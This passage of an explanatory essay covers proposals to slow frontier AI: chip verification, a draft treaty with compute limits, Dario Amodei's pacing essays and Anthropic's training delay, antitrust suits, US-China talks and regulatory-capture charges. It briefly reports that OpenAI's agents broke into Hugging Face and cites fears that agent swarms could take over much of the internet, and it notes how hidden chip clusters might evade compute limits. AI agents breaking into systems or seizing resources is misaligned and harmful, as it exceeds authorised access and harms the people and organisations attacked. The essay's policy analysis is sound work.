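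Three sets of negotiations are a small sample, although the arms races behind them account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming in two centuries. Maurer's work on Nixon suggests a different obstacle, which is that leaders want agreements that favour them. Coe and Vaynman reply that a government seeking superiority should still want it as cheaply as possible, so this motive alone cannot explain why agreements are rare.

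Under one theory of arms control, limits should be hardest for things that are small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods, so they should be harder for cyber weapons than for warships. AI resembles both. A large data centre is hard to hide, as a warship is, but the same chips can answer customers' questions one day and train a new model the next. Inspectors in the building would also be close to the model's weights, which are worth stealing. The theory suggests that China would risk more than the United States by allowing inspections, since they are least dangerous where private firms own the sites and the press already reports most of what inspectors would see.

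AI also differs from the weapons in the model because it earns money and may help to cure diseases. Two countries that stop improving AI would save money, as they would if they stopped building battleships, but they would also give up some of these benefits. They therefore have less to gain from an agreement, unless both governments think the danger is large.

### What inspectors could check

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to count because a frontier model needs thousands of them, they are expensive and specialised, and very few companies can make the best ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how inspectors might use visits and continuous monitoring to confirm the number and type of chips in data centres, then leave alone any site without enough computing power for a large training run.

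The owners of the remaining sites would have to show that they were not training a large model. Switching the chips off would prove this, but it could seriously disrupt services that people depend on. A chip that could run finished models but was very bad at training them would solve much of the problem. The chips now sold for running models are not limited enough for this.

josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, separates methods that one country can use alone from those that need the other's cooperation. Coe and Vaynman's theory makes this distinction important. A government can trace chip sales, watch a site's power use and recruit informants without asking anyone. These methods can probably find a large data centre, but they will struggle to show what its chips are doing.

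Better algorithms make any limit on computing power weaker over time. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about a factor of three each year, so after two years a training run about one-ninth the size gives the same result. A limit that is safe when governments agree to it may be much too high a few years later.

### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote the full text of a treaty that would halt progress towards AI much smarter than people, perhaps for decades, while letting people go on using existing models. MIRI, an American non-profit, has warned for many years that such an AI could wipe out humanity.

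The United States and China would run the treaty through a joint council that could add other countries. The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would ban another run of that size.

Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can do roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second at its peak and perhaps half that in practice. At the practical rate, 16 chips would take about a week to reach the lower limit and about two years to reach the upper one. A hundred hidden groups of 16 chips, working together without any loss of speed, could reach the upper limit in about a week. Real networks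 would lose a lot of speed, so verification researchers worry about methods of training across many sites that reduce this loss.

The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms could otherwise make up for fewer chips. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary spying. Inspectors would make sure that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. Members would begin with export controls and sanctions against countries that refused to join, and could go as far as disrupting those countries' AI work.

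Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up the American lead and the benefits of better AI, and that it might expose sensitive information. They think a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by the United States and China without the rest of the world might gain a couple of years.

The treaty would not remove the American lead at once. The United States would keep the models it has already trained, and no Chinese lab could legally use as much computing to train an equal. But the United States would lose the ability to turn its extra chips into better models. China would gain an equal place on the council and an end to the race, which is more than Britain offered France for giving up submarines.

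Scher and colleagues admit that no government has the will to adopt their plan, so they suggest starting with small steps that build trust. They also wrote that once a model can do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would require more invasive inspections. Less than a year later, Dario Amodei wrote that AI's growing ability to build its successors was already the main reason for faster progress. If he is right, a treaty that controls only training would no longer be enough.

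### Amodei's proposals and Anthropic's delay

In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a "global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause AI, loosely modelled on the treaties on intermediate-range missiles. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician, told Scientific American that he didn't think this was a genuine call to slow down. He said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to keep going at full speed.

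On 12 September, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for changing his mind about a slowdown. AI was now speeding up its own development, and he feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within 6–12 months. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

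He proposed three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what other labs did. Second, labs in democratic countries, with help from their governments, would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

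Amodei thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and that coordinated pacing could provide that time while preserving the United States' lead. This can work only if China slows down too. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that American labs are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead", so a slowdown of a year or two by democratic countries alone would erase that lead.

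In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) moved from international policy to American law. He asked Congress to require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. He also wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous models, and labs to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. He still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

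Anthropic's CEO announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect its weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. He said no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

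The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks the delay will matter much less than that. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though the group suspects that its model's estimate is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can apply what it learns to the model when training starts.

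In Lifland's modelling, the 14-day wait matters more. If Anthropic kept to it the whole time AI is taking over AI research, the wait would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. Waiting 60 to 90 days for every improvement would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty.

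If Lifland is right about the six weeks, the delay was less useful and less of a sacrifice than it sounds. It would shorten Anthropic's lead over China by days, although a late release could still lose it customers. The delay may help security more than the estimate suggests, because the model covers only the pace of progress. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, also pointed out that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from improving models to making them safe.

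Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, American labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. By the arithmetic above, each month of the pause shortens the American lead by a month, so the United States could wait only a few months for an answer. Lifland accepts this loss because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years, longer than any American lead would last.

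### The other labs and the antitrust suit

The attack on Hugging Face changed how OpenAI's leaders talked about speed. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said the attack had forced the company to pause its own training, and that labs might have to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare. That month more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to pace AI. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the objections that followed, including that the labs were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves.

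When Amodei published his September essay, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed with him within a day. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, adds Satya Nadella of Microsoft to the list and notes that Jensen Huang of Nvidia had already dissented. The list does not include Mark Zuckerberg, whose company, Meta, has generally opposed new rules. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI and began funding political groups that support candidates who favour light regulation.

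Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". A lab that slows down alone falls behind the others, so the obvious answer is for the labs to agree to slow down together.

American antitrust law makes it risky for AI labs to agree to slow down. Competitors that agree to hold back a product usually break the law, and good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. *Coordinated Pausing* sets out four ways for labs to stop when tests find dangerous abilities, from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a legal duty, and identifies antitrust law as a particular obstacle.

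On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to let labs discuss safety, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' views on the issue in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators.

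The labs face much less legal risk from a limit that Congress imposes than from one they arrange privately, and American courts generally protect companies that lobby for a law even when it would hurt their rivals. A lab that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down would therefore have a good legal reason to ask the government for rules, which weakens one of the objections to the July statement.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

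Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in the United States in September 2026 and again in Shenzhen in November. After the September summit, the American government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel, which Amodei welcomed in a footnote to his second essay, resembles the direct link that the United States and the Soviet Union set up after the Cuban missile crisis. It is easy to accept because it should help both sides without changing which one leads.

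The two governments described the Shenzhen talks differently. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Such an agreement would have gone further than the understanding Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

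China had already made its own proposals. In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, in which his government asked all countries to keep AI under human control. It also defended every country's equal right to develop AI and opposed exclusive groups and supply chain barriers, a plain reference to American chip controls. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China offered Shanghai as its headquarters. Neither proposal limits how capable models may become.

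A country that is behind has good reason to ask for equal rights and open trade, just as France asked for submarines. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a deal that binds both countries.

A pause by both countries would keep China in second place, while a ceiling at the current American level would let it catch up. A ceiling somewhat above today's best models would also let China catch up, but later. If the ceiling were six points higher than those models, American labs would reach it in six months and Chinese labs in 15, so the United States would keep its lead for more than a year. China might accept that delay in exchange for a certain end to the race.

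Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". China would then be accepting limits from a rival that was also restricting its access to chips. The Baruch Plan had a similar problem, since it asked the Soviet Union to open its factories while the United States still had the only bombs. The United States could offer to relax its chip controls in return for inspections. But *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei supports three bills to tighten them.

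### The charge that leaders want to keep rivals out

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets the rules that suit it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". According to Fortune, he argued in August 2026 that a regulator would make models wait for approval and handicap the United States against China. He called such a regulator a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences.

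Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants more regulation but doesn't think Amodei should design it, because Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. When Karpf wrote, the company had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to go public, which it did in November. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai makes a similar point about the June proposal, which came days after reports that Anthropic had filed to go public. It adds that the proposed pause depended on labs in several countries stopping together, so Anthropic was not committing itself to anything.

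Rules can favour large companies. If tests and audits cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1 per cent of income for a company that earns $20 billion, but 20 per cent for one that earns $100 million. In 2023 Altman suggested to the Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models, and licensing is a classic way to keep newcomers out of a market.

Lobbying records only weakly support the charge of regulatory capture. OpenSecrets, which compiles federal disclosures, puts Meta's spending in 2024 at about $24 million, OpenAI's at $1.8 million and Anthropic's at $0.7 million. Meta, the largest spender, opposed most new rules, though it also lobbies on many subjects besides AI. Time reported in 2023 that OpenAI had privately urged European officials not to class its general-purpose models as high-risk while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for regulation. That was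 hypocritical, but OpenAI was trying to escape rules, whereas capture would mean using them against rivals.

Amodei's requests also differ from what a company seeking regulatory capture would normally want. Lawfare reports that he has repeatedly asked lawmakers to spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which Anthropic supported, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Companies that want rules for their own protection usually ask for federal law to override stricter state laws and to shield companies that comply from lawsuits. Amodei wants states to be free to go further in most areas, and he opposes any such shield.

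The charge is much stronger when the rival is China. Tarun Chhabra, who leads Anthropic's national security policy, told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025). Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) calls it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) reports that Amodei told CBS News he has "a hawkish position on China". Anthropic openly wants to hold back its main foreign competitors. It says it fears what an authoritarian government would do with powerful AI, and the policy also protects its sales.

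Others think Anthropic is harming the leader, the United States. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump, who had posted that week about winning the AI race. He is right about a slowdown that binds only American companies, because Chinese companies could keep their pace and narrow the gap. Such a slowdown would also do little to protect Anthropic from Moonshot or DeepSeek, though it could protect Anthropic from a smaller American lab that was catching up.

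Fear of losing control of AI extends beyond the companies that would gain from rules. MIRI sells no models, and the treaty it proposes would end the United States' lead. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July statement, compared an AI-driven jump in progress to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". In an October poll that josefely cites, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, though many of them may have been thinking of jobs or electricity bills.

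People who sincerely fear AI can still disagree about which limits a leader should support. A lab that worried only about losing control of AI might accept a ceiling that let China catch up, as MIRI does. Amodei has not proposed such a ceiling. He says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and someone with no shares in Anthropic who agreed with him about China would reach the same position.
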